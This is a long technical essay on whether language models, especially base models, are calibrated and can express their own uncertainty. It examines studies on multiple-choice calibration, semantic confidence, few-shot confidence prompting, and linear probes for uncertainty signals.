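Calibration depended a lot on the question format. A model has to see the options before it chooses, or the wording problem returns. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against the new option, and putting 20 examples in the prompt didn't help.

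This seems to count against the elicitation hypothesis. A model can be calibrated on an ordinary multiple-choice question just by weighing the options against each other, but "none of the above" requires it to judge whether any of the other options is right, which is closer to knowing whether it knows the answer.

However, the models did well when Kadavath and colleagues showed them a single option, either the correct one or a random wrong one, and asked whether it was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. So I think the failure came more from the phrase "none of the above" than from an inability to judge single answers. A model calibrated to how often that phrase is right in ordinary text will be miscalibrated if researchers make it right more often. Still, a random wrong option can be easy to reject, and P(True), which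 asks a model about an answer it has proposed itself, is a harder test.

Later base models give similar results. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, according to an OpenAI chart that Kalai and colleagues reproduce. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, tested 15 open base models and their instruction-tuned versions, all with 1 to 13 billion parameters. On about 420 general-knowledge questions, all 30 models had an ECE of roughly 0.1 or less on at least one measure of uncertainty. That's a lenient standard, since they tried more than a dozen measures on each model. Comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions is more informative. Calibration was significantly worse after instruction tuning on many of the measures, though some measures improved on open-ended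 questions.

### Training past the point of calibration

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) finetuned RoBERTa and T5, two families of much smaller models, to classify text, for example by sentiment or topic. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, they concluded that such models don't learn to be calibrated during training. This seems to contradict all of the above, but the training they studied was finetuning rather than pretraining.

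As finetuning went on, the models became more confident in both their right and wrong answers. At first accuracy rose too, and ECE went up and down. Later accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising, so ECE got worse. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finetuned T5 was right 86.5% of the time with an average confidence of 94.9%. Its average confidence on wrong answers was 84.1%.

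This is consistent with the loss argument, which applies to a model whose loss on new text is near a minimum. Nakkiran and colleagues discuss the same problem in image classifiers. Developers of classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new examples has started to rise, while developers of language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises. The later stage of finetuning that Chen and colleagues describe looks like the classifier case.

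They also treat rising confidence in wrong answers as a sign of miscalibration, but it needn't be one. Model A's average confidence in its wrong answers is 60% and the relabelled model B's is 37.5%, yet both models are perfectly calibrated. Average confidence in wrong answers depends on accuracy and discrimination as well as calibration.

Another result in the same paper favours the rival view. Chen and colleagues trained T5 on answers marked right or wrong to predict whether its own classifications were right. On the sentence task, its average confidence in wrong answers fell from 84.1% to 43.3%, while its confidence in right ones fell only from 96.5% to 84.3%. A separate T5 model trained to do the same job did about as well, with 45.8% on wrong answers and 84.7% on right ones. They concluded that the gain came from the task being learnable rather than from the model checking itself. But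 both models started from the same pretraining, so the second was not fully independent of the first. In both cases, ECE also rose from about 8 points to about 12, so the training widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers but made calibration worse.

### From tokens to meanings

Most questions don't come with lettered options. The loss scores the wording of an answer, so it isn't obvious that training on it should produce calibration over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why it often does.

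They start with a function $B$ that sorts every possible answer to a question $x$ into groups, such as "Paris" and "Rome". The model's probability for a group $k$ is the total probability of the strings in it:

$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p_\theta(z\mid x)$$

The largest of these is the semantic confidence.

Now suppose that, among questions with 70% semantic confidence, the most probable meaning is right only 60% of the time. As before, the model could lower its loss by lowering its confidence. But no single number controls that confidence, so the model has to lower the probability of every string that means "Paris" and do the same for the leading answer to every other question where it has 70% confidence, without changing its confidence on questions where it is already accurate.

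In this example it could multiply the probability of each string in the leading group by 9/14, then rescale. The group's 0.70 becomes 0.45, the rest stays at 0.30, and dividing by their total of 0.75 gives the group 60%. The loss falls by the same 0.023 as in the single-token case.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if no adjustment that uses one multiplying factor for each level of semantic confidence lowers its loss. The slope of the loss with respect to the logarithm of the factor is confidence minus accuracy, so it is zero only when the two match. When confidence is 0.70 and accuracy is 0.60, the slope is 0.10, and a smaller factor would lower the loss.

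They also prove an approximate version, which implies that under cross-entropy loss, a model with a calibration error of $\varepsilon$ could lower its loss by at least $2\varepsilon^2$ per answer. Correcting an error of 10 points would therefore lower the loss by at least 0.02, but correcting one of 2 points might lower it by less than 0.001, so training only weakly favors removing such small errors.

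**The argument assumes that pretraining finds the improvements that are easy to learn.** If a model could easily learn an adjustment that lowered its loss, pretraining would already have taught it. A related theorem shows roughly that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimizing the loss over slightly larger networks leaves none of those adjustments useful. But real pretraining isn't guaranteed to find that minimum. The assumption must also hold for trivia questions and mathematics problems separately, not just on average over the whole training text. I find it plausible, mainly because it doesn't require the model to be optimal in general.

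**The adjustment is easy if the model can predict its own answers.** A language model can't change the probability of a whole answer directly. It has to do so one token at a time, starting with the first. Let $g$ be the probability that the answer will end up in the leading group, given the tokens written so far and the candidate for the next one. To apply a factor $r$ to the leading group, the model has to change each next-token probability like this:

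$$p_{\text{new}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{old}}\times\bigl[1-(1-r)\,g\bigr]$$

With $r=9/14$, the multiplier for the first token "Paris" is 9/14, because $g$ is 1. For "Rome" it is 1, because $g$ is 0. "The" could begin "The capital of France is Paris" or the same sentence with another city. If 70% of the answers beginning with "The" mean Paris, its multiplier is 0.75. After rescaling, the probability of "Paris" falls by a seventh and that of "Rome" rises by a third. The probability of "The" doesn't change, and the model can make the correction later, when it names the city.

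The model needs two numbers to make this adjustment: its semantic confidence before it writes anything, which determines the factor, and $g$, which it has to update as it writes. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these numbers, a small circuit added to the model could make the adjustment, but they don't prove that training would find this circuit. They also simplify the condition for their experiments, and conjecture that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed.

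If the theory is right, a model has an estimate close to its semantic confidence (the frequency of its leading answer) before it generates its first token, without any sampling. To form this estimate, the model has to predict its own answer but doesn't have to identify the correct one. Because pretraining has made the frequency of the leading answer match the rate at which that answer is right, the estimate would already be on a calibrated scale, as the strong version of the elicitation hypothesis requires.

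Calibrated samples make it more likely that a model has an internal estimate of its confidence, but they don't establish it. According to the theory, self-prediction should lead to calibration, but this doesn't rule out other causes of calibration. A model that perfectly reproduced the distribution of its training text would be calibrated whether or not it could predict its own answers in advance. And "available" means only that a small addition to the network could compute the number.

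### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with roughly 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models). Each prompt included five examples. The models answered with a word or phrase, with a full sentence or, for mathematics only, by writing out their working before the answer (chain of thought).

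For each question they sampled 50 answers and grouped them by meaning, using another language model where simple text matching wasn't enough. They measured calibration with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that replaces the bins with a smooth curve. The theory predicts low calibration error for base models that answer directly. It doesn't predict this for models trained with a loss other than cross-entropy. It also doesn't predict it for chain of thought, because a model usually can't tell what answer it will reach before it works through the problem.

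The results for three Qwen3 models on competition mathematics show the pattern:

| Model and answer style | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short answer | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, chain of thought | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned, short answer | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Instruction-tuned, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
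| Instruction-tuned, chain of thought | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

The base models that answered directly were off by 3 points or less. Across all four sets of questions, nearly every base model was well calibrated in these two styles, including models with under a billion parameters. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. In the multiple-choice results of Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, larger models were better calibrated.

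The errors above 0.9 are startling, because a model can only reach them by giving nearly the same answer every time and nearly always being wrong. These figures may describe an unusual subset of answers, though, because Qwen models often wrote out their working even when the prompt asked for a short answer, and Nakkiran and colleagues discarded those longer responses.

Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. A comparison of three related 7-billion-parameter models helps to show why. The first was the base model, Mistral-7B. The second was Mistral-7B after supervised finetuning, which uses cross-entropy loss to train a model to imitate example answers. The third was the second model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour answers that people or other models preferred. The DPO model was much worse calibrated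 than the other two.

This suggests that the choice of loss matters more than whether there is any post-training. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Nakkiran and colleagues write that "instruction-tuning procedures" systematically break calibration, whereas in the earlier version they attributed the problem to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning. The new wording covers DPO better, but it is too broad to fit the supervised model. A higher calibration error doesn't mean that the underlying signal is gone, since rescaling can sometimes correct the error.

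Base models that were calibrated when they answered mathematics questions directly became underconfident when they used chain-of-thought reasoning first. On GSM8K, the most common of the 50 sampled answers was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples agreed on it. If 60% of the samples reach the right answer on every question, the semantic confidence is 60% and the accuracy is 100%. The instruction-tuned models were also underconfident on GSM8K when they reasoned first, but overconfident on the competition problems.

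Nakkiran and colleagues also tested more directly whether models can predict their own answers. They used LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. For each GSM8K training question, they sampled 50 answers from a base model, extracted the final answer from each, and trained the added weights to produce these directly from the question. When the sampled answers used chain of thought, the model had to predict the final answer without writing out the reasoning.

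They then used 2,000 held-out questions to measure how far the LoRA model's predicted distribution was from the base model's actual one. They did this for five Qwen2.5 models in all three answer styles, for 15 comparisons in total. Calibration error was low where a model could predict its own answers well and high where it couldn't.

A strength of the check is that its training data contained no information about which answers were right, so the LoRA weights couldn't have learned which subjects the model does badly on.

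But the correlation comes from only 15 points, all from one model family and one set of questions, and most of the badly calibrated points involve chain of thought. Anything else about chain of thought that harms calibration would produce much the same correlation. The most useful exception is the smallest model answering in full sentences, which predicted its own answers poorly and was poorly calibrated without chain of thought. For short answers, the test is close to trivial, because a model that already answers in one word only has to keep doing so. The LoRA weights also had many examples to learn from, so the result shows that the model can learn to predict its own answers, as the theory requires, but not that it was already doing so.

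### Calibrated models still make mistakes

It may seem odd to credit base models with good calibration when they so readily make things up. Kalai and colleagues argue that the two go together. They compare generating text with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. The test for this task is half true statements from the training distribution and half random errors, and the model counts a statement as valid if it gives it more than a threshold probability. They prove that

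$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ is the gap between $\hat p(A)$ and $p(A)$ from the rescaling argument. If a model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, its misclassification rate is high. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. The only way left to avoid errors is a large $\delta$, meaning poor calibration.

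Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already proved a version of this for facts that follow no pattern. Their lower bound on the error rate depends on the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The same reasoning gives no statistical reason to expect errors on arithmetic or on facts that the training data repeats.

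A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make anything up, but it would be very bad at predicting text. A calibrated base model with no information about someone's birthday gives each date a probability of about 0.3%. Any date it then produces will almost certainly be wrong, even though its probabilities are calibrated.

A confident-sounding false answer isn't evidence that a model lacks information about its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement between the answers indicates that the model was uncertain, even though no single answer expressed doubt.

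### Why a model may be unable to report its calibrated probabilities

The loss argument gives no reason to expect good verbalized confidence, because training documents state their authors' confidence, not the model's. A perfectly calibrated model would assign the right probability to each percentage an author might write, but those percentages could still have no connection to how often the model's own answers are right.

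The internal estimate in the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't guarantee calibrated verbalized confidence either. The model would use that estimate to adjust the probabilities of words like "Paris" and "Rome". Pretraining rarely requires it to use the same estimate when it states its confidence as a number, so it may never learn to do so. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether verbalized confidence can become calibrated in a similar way.

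Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, studied copies of the open models Olmo 3 and Marin saved at different points during pretraining. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, a form of semantic confidence gave Marin's 8-billion-parameter model an AUROC of 0.886 with no confidence training. LoRA finetuning on marked answers from the same checkpoints reached 0.890, so the probabilities from pretraining alone ranked answers almost as well as the finetuned confidence did. But in early experiments, asking such models to state their confidence without training them to do so worked poorly enough that Wang and colleagues left this method out of the study.

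## Can a base model report its uncertainty from a few examples alone?

A base model may state its confidence badly because it has no useful signal, or only because the prompt doesn't make clear what should follow the word "confidence". Few-shot prompting helps to separate these explanations because the examples show the model what to write without changing its weights. Any confidence it then gives must be something the pretrained network can already compute from the question and the examples.

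But a model could use the examples to find a signal it already has or to learn something new.

### Finding a task or learning one

*In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that language models can both choose a familiar task and infer an unfamiliar rule. Examples sometimes help even when their labels are wrong, which suggests that models mainly use them to identify the kind of task. But models can also learn a new rule from a prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models tested learned to apply swapped labels, such as "non-hate" for hateful text, on tasks that involved understanding a given text.

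The elicitation hypothesis needs the examples to work in the first way. Four changes to the prompt can help to tell the two apart:

| Change | If the examples only point to an existing signal | If the model learns from the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Add more examples | Gains level off early | Gains continue as the examples cover more kinds of question |
| Shuffle the labels among the examples | Little effect | Confidence gets worse |
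| Test on questions unlike the examples | Gains carry over | Gains shrink |
| Change the share of right answers in the examples | Little effect | Confidence moves towards the new share |

The number of examples limits what a model can learn from them. Twenty true-or-false labels contain at most 20 bits of information about which answers are right. That is enough for a rough estimate of the model's overall accuracy. If the model is right 60% of the time, the share of right answers in a random sample of 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points. But 20 labels are far too few to show which of several hundred topics the model is bad at. So a prompt of this size could correct the scale of an uncertainty signal the model already has, but could hardly teach it a detailed new way to predict its errors.

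Shuffled labels are harder to interpret. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that pairs "vanish" with "appear" and "short" with "tall", then ends with "increase" for the model to complete. Shuffling the pairs hides that the task is to give opposites, so a model that can already produce opposites would fail because it couldn't identify the task. A drop in performance therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the ability from the examples, though if performance doesn't drop, the examples probably only elicited an ability the model already had.

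The effect of shuffling labels also varies between models. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), 32 examples with shuffled labels cut the accuracy of the largest Qwen3-VL model from 81.1% to 57.5%, so it was evidently using the labels. The smallest model's accuracy stayed at about 63%. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that two audio models followed the output format equally well with shuffled labels, and suggests that such models use examples mostly to learn the format and the set of possible answers. Neither result concerns confidence, so how models use few-shot examples of confidence would need to be tested separately.

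### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues ran an early few-shot test of self-evaluation on Anthropic's base models. A model first answered a question about trivia, arithmetic, a missing word, a school mathematics problem or a short program. To measure P(True), the researchers then gave the model a second prompt containing the question, its answer labelled as the "proposed answer", and the options "(A) True" and "(B) False".

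In the paper's zero-shot setting, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%, but the 52-billion-parameter model still gave noticeably higher values to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Putting 20 examples from the same question set in the prompt made P(True) reasonably well calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than it improved AUROC.

This favours the middle version of the hypothesis over the strong one, because the examples mostly corrected the scale, as relabelling did for model B.

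However, the comparison doesn't show where the new scale came from. The "zero-shot" results in the paper's appendix used a fixed prompt with six handwritten examples, three marked true and three marked false. If the model had picked up that share, we would expect values near 50%. The 20 examples came from the test set, so they could have given the model a rough idea of how often answers to those questions were right. Kadavath and colleagues didn't test this by varying the share of true answers while keeping the questions the same.

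On programming and school mathematics, answers that the model gave a P(True) above 50% were more often right with the fixed prompt than with the 20-example prompt. Kadavath and colleagues suggest this may be because answers to these questions are long. The 20-example prompt still had the better Brier score on every set.

Kadavath and colleagues improved the results further by showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking it to judge one of them. In their example, the question is who the third president of the United States was. The samples are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model has to judge "James Monroe". Showing the samples helped significantly on short-answer questions, but less on programming and school mathematics.

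The extra samples put some of the model's uncertainty directly into the prompt, where any reader can see that the samples disagree and that only one says Monroe. The gain therefore doesn't show that the network already had this information internally and, if anything, suggests that it didn't. Nakkiran and colleagues theorize that a calibrated base model can easily estimate the distribution of its answers. If P(True) already made full use of such an estimate, seeing five samples should have added little.

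Few-shot prompting was less successful when the model had to predict its performance before answering. Kadavath and colleagues asked the model "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and had it reply with a percentage. They had hoped examples would help a lot on unfamiliar kinds of question, but early experiments showed no major gains, and they switched to training a separate output.

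### Examples that show only the format

If the strong version were true, a few examples with arbitrary confidence scores should be enough to get a base model to report its uncertainty. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) contains an early form of this idea. Its best prompt for stated confidence included made-up questions, answers and scores to show the format without giving any information about the task.

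Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, used a similar method on 16 base models and compared them with 14 instruction-tuned ones. In the eight classification tasks, each prompt for a base model had two worked examples with confidence scores from 0 to 10. The scores were 5 and 6 in one prompt and 4 and 5 in the other, regardless of the questions. The model then answered a new question and gave its own score.

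The base models' scores had an average correlation of only 0.118 with the probabilities they gave to their chosen answers. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.191, compared with 0.287 for the instruction-tuned models. Smaller base models often wrote 8 or 10 regardless of the question, while larger ones used more of the scale and their scores followed the probabilities more closely.

The scores in the examples strongly affected the model's scores. If both examples had the same score, the model's scores tended to bunch together. Very high example scores pushed the model's scores up. After a search, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose pairs such as 5 and 6 because they avoided the worst of these effects. If the model were simply reporting a number it already had on the right scale, two arbitrary example scores should have affected it much less.

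This is fairly good evidence against the strong version for written confidence. It is weaker evidence about the middle version, since two examples with no information about correctness give the model no way to correct its scale. The correlation also compares written confidence with answer probabilities, not with correctness, so a model's written confidence could in principle still separate right answers from wrong ones using some other signal.

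A better experiment would give the same base model two sets of examples, one with real labels and the other with the same labels shuffled. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar control for finetuning rather than prompting. On multiple-choice questions, Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.535 before finetuning, 0.616 after finetuning on real confidence targets and 0.523 after finetuning on shuffled ones. The real targets mattered, but the last two AUROCs describe very different sets of answers, because only 66 of the 498 responses from the model trained on shuffled targets were in a readable format, compared with 470 from the model trained on real ones.

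### Does feedback in the prompt set the scale?

Two experiments gave models a record of their own successes and failures in the prompt. The results show what such feedback can do, but both experiments used post-trained models, so they don't show how a base model would respond to it.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming jobs, one after another. A model gained $1 if it accepted a job and succeeded, and lost $1 if it accepted and failed. Before each decision, it had to estimate its chance of success. They chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them, and left all earlier jobs and results in the prompt.

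By the ninth job, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%, although a model that based its confidence on the success rate in the prompt should have moved towards 50%. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 became somewhat less overconfident. AUROC rose slightly for most models and fell for several of the smaller ones. So these models made little use of the results in the prompt, either to correct their overall confidence or to predict which jobs they could do.

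In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave four models more explicit feedback. Each model answered 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, stated its confidence and received a score that rewarded honest probabilities. The researchers then placed a record of all 50 rounds before questions from three other sets, covering academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics.

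On average, the record alone lowered ECE from 0.311 to 0.279 and raised AUROC from 0.641 to 0.658. AUROC rose for Gemma-3-27B, from 0.558 to 0.651, and for Llama-3.1-8B. But it fell by about 0.03 for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, which were more accurate and had started with much better AUROCs.

Calibration improved on subjects the record didn't cover, and in a version that also used chain of thought, 10 rounds worked about as well as 50. Both results fit the idea that the model needed only a small correction. But after each round, the record also labelled the model "overconfident", "underconfident" or "well-calibrated" based on its results so far. The "overconfident" label alone could have lowered the model's confidence on later questions. Fang and colleagues didn't test a record with false or shuffled feedback, so we don't know how much the real results contributed.

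### Examples can also make calibration worse

The improvement in P(True) doesn't extend to every kind of confidence. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) measured the probabilities models assigned to their answers with zero to eight examples in the prompt. In most settings with few examples, accuracy and calibration error rose together, and both rose sharply with the first example. By contrast, five examples had improved the calibration of Anthropic's base models on multiple-choice questions.

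*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that examples clearly lowered the ECE of Flan-T5-large, an instruction-tuned model, on only two of seven classification datasets. This is only rough evidence, because some of the figures look wrong. On SST-2, which has two labels, the paper gives an accuracy of 95% and an ECE of 0.915. The more probable of two labels must have a probability of at least 50%, so at that accuracy ECE couldn't be much above 0.5.

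Results for written confidence are mixed too. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* that three examples improved the stated confidence of instruction-tuned models on school mathematics but not consistently on trivia. GPT-3 improved with 50 examples, which suggests that a handful may often be too few to correct the scale, though the models and tasks also differ.

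### Predicting a judge's scores

*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) makes a much stronger claim for few-shot prompting. Base models answered open-ended requests and then predicted how another model, GPT-5.4, would score each answer from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They saw only a few examples of the format first.

They call the agreement between the two sets of scores "calibration" and define it as

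$$\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the average difference between the model's scores and the judge's. This isn't calibration as defined earlier. It measures whether the model can predict a judge's opinion, and the model never states a probability that its answer is correct.

Qwen3-4B-Base reached an agreement between 0.50 and 0.70 on three sets of open-ended requests. An agreement of 0.70 corresponds to an average error of about 1.5 points on the 0–9 scale, and 0.50 to about 2.6 points. On a fourth set, HelpSteer2, the judge's score was among the model's five most probable digits 77% of the time, compared with 50% for five digits chosen at random.

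Zhang, Shan and colleagues conclude that the ability to report uncertainty is largely present before training. But random guessing is too weak a baseline, because a model could beat it by always writing the same typical scores. The paper doesn't report how well that would work.

The base model gave the same scores, 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2, to both sample answers in the paper's appendix. The judge's scores were 2, 1, 8, 4 and 4 for the first answer and 2, 2, 8, 2 and 4 for the second. The model's agreement with the judge was 0.39 and 0.47, whereas writing 4 for everything would have scored 0.64 and 0.60. These examples illustrate the base model's mistakes, so they probably aren't typical.

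The averages raise the same doubt, however. The judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence was 7.1 on AlpacaEval, 5.8 on HelpSteer2, 5.1 on Arena-Hard and 5.0 on WildBench, and the base model's agreement fell in the same order. A model that always gave itself high scores for quality would produce this pattern even if it couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues then trained the model in two alternating phases. The first used reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined answer quality (70%) and agreement with the judge (30%). The second replaced the model's scores with the judge's and finetuned the model to reproduce them. They applied the loss only to the score tokens, so this phase didn't directly train the answers. They also balanced the examples so that very low and very high scores were well represented.

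They repeated this cycle 15 times on the same 160 requests, first with Qwen3-4B-Base and then with Llama-3-8B-Base. The table gives agreement with the judge before and after training:

| Question set | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.632 | 0.731 | 0.501 | 0.749 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.702 | 0.746 | 0.580 | 0.682 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 | 0.517 | 0.609 | 0.380 | 0.511 |
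| WildBench v2 | 0.504 | 0.609 | 0.369 | 0.531 |

Agreement improved on every set for both models, and answer quality didn't fall. The trained models also agreed better than the base models with two judges not used in training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The trained Qwen model's agreement stayed fairly steady across the range of the judge's scores, which couldn't happen if the model always wrote the same scores. Each result comes from a single training run.

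The paper presents its small number of requests, 160, as evidence that training only brought out an existing ability. Reinforcement learning alone on about 5,000 requests gave less improvement. However, the model wrote eight answers to each of the 160 requests in each cycle, so the judge could have scored up to 19,200 answers, with five scores for each. This is far more information than a few-shot prompt contains.

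Most of the gain in agreement also came from training directly on the judge's scores. Without any reinforcement learning updates, Qwen reached 0.606 on Arena-Hard and 0.601 on WildBench, almost the same as with the full method. The 160 requests can't have covered every subject in the tests, so the model must have relied on general features of good and bad answers that it had learned in pretraining. It may still have needed training to learn how those features relate to the judge's scores. The paper doesn't report whether the base model's few-shot scores were higher for the answers the judge preferred within each question set. That correlation would be needed to show that the base model could already connect those features to the judge's scores.

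## Is there a confidence signal inside the model before it is asked?

Few-shot prompting shows only what a base model can express in its output. A probe can test whether the activations contain a confidence signal that the output does not show. To find out whether the model uses such a signal, researchers have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output.

### What a probe can and can't show

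If a linear probe predicts better than chance which new answers are right, information about correctness is readable from the activations, but the model may not use it. For example, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that probes could read the confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B at positions in the prompt where changing the activations had no effect on the confidence it stated.

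A probe can also learn the task from its labels. In Qwen2.5-7B, the activation at each token and layer has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of a few thousand training examples, even a random one. Testing the probe on new questions can detect memorization, but it can't detect whether the probe has learned to recognize questions that the model is bad at, as in the earlier multiplication example.

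It helps to know how many labels a probe needs. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured this for the truth of short factual statements. Each true statement had a false twin that differed only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps". The false answers were true of other people, so the wording gave little away. Wu and Wei trained linear probes on the last token of each statement with between 32 and a million labels, and defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC. For Qwen2.5 base models, the error after training on $D$ labels was roughly

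$$E(D)=E_{\min}+\frac{0.5-E_{\min}}{1+(D/D_0)^{0.61}}$$

An error of 0.5 is chance, $E_{\min}$ is the lowest error that a probe can reach on that model, and $D_0$ is the number of labels that takes it halfway there. The halfway point was about 1,800 labels for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 99 for the 7-billion model and only 15 for the 72-billion one. (The last figure is an extrapolation, since no probe had fewer than 32 labels.)

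A probe can't learn from fifteen labels which of many thousands of facts are true, so the distinction must already be easy to find in the largest model's activations. A probe that needs thousands of labels is harder to interpret, but two other results suggest that the probes didn't learn the distinction from the labels alone. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network didn't help, even with a million labels. Probes trained with 100,000 labels on the language model's first layer, where the words have barely been processed, stayed close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.60.

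However, these statements came from a database. As with P(True), a model's own answers are a harder test.

### Uncertainty directions in base models

In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained a probe at every layer of a model to predict, from the activations just before the model's answer, whether that answer would be right. Unlike the embedding probe in the GPT-3 experiments, these probes used activations from the model that answered the questions. They tested six models that they treated as base models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 16 question sets covering facts, common sense, school science, mathematics and programming.

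The weights of such a probe define a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the probe predicts a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues call this an uncertainty direction.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' accuracy ranged from 58% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 76% on several factual sets, and averaged 69%. Cohen and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is the right baseline only if the model answers half the questions correctly. If a model gets 70% of a question set wrong, a probe that always predicts "wrong" is 70% accurate. They also report the best layer for each question set, which can inflate the accuracy. The results give some support to the weak version of the elicitation hypothesis, but AUROC would have been a better measure.

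The directions mostly differ across question sets. The stronger evidence for this is that a probe trained on one question set usually performed near chance on the others. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the directions were also close to perpendicular to one another, but this alone is weak evidence, because two noisy estimates of the same direction can easily be almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

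Some probes did transfer. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on any of the three mathematics sets worked on the other two, and there was some transfer among the factual sets. Cohen and colleagues conclude that models learn several types of uncertainty. The rival view explains the pattern at least as well. If each probe had learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong in the probe's training set, such as problems with many steps, a probe trained on mathematics would be useless for trivia. If the middle version were right and a single signal already ranked answers across subjects, these probes should have transferred much better.

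Cohen and colleagues also asked three of the models whether they knew the answer to each question. The accuracy of these self-assessments correlated with the accuracy of the probes, with coefficients between 0.38 and 0.45. If each question set counts as one data point, there are only 16 data points, so correlations of this size could be due to chance.

They report that instruction tuning strengthens the signal, moves it to earlier layers and improves transfer between question sets. The size of the gain depends on how one measures it. Averaged over the 16 question sets, their best-layer result rises from 68.7% to 72.5% with instruction tuning for Llama-3.1-8B, but falls slightly from 72.3% to 72.0% for Qwen3-14B.

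The answer to a question can also be uncertain because the question is ambiguous, regardless of what the model knows. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026) identifies directions that represent ambiguity in the activations of instruction-tuned models. Shifting activations along them only slightly changed the models' judgments of whether a sentence was ambiguous, but finetuning that favoured these directions improved calibration more than finetuning that favoured random ones.

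### What pretraining and post-training contribute

Probes on models saved partway through training can show when information becomes readable. An early study, *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* by Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), used 360 checkpoints of Amber, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at distinguishing true from false answers rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated.

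In October 2026, Wu and Wei published results for the open model OLMo-3 that show a longer rise. The table lists AUROCs for probes trained on a million of their true and false statements.

| Stage of training | OLMo-3 7B | OLMo-3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (10,000 steps for 7B, 15,000 for 32B) | 0.714 | 0.823 |
| End of the main stage of pretraining | 0.849 | 0.897 |
| Released base model | 0.889 | 0.928 |
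| After post-training | 0.904 | 0.938 |

Almost all of the readable information was there before post-training, which added 0.015 for the smaller model and 0.010 for the larger one. Nearly all of this gain came from supervised finetuning, the first step of post-training.

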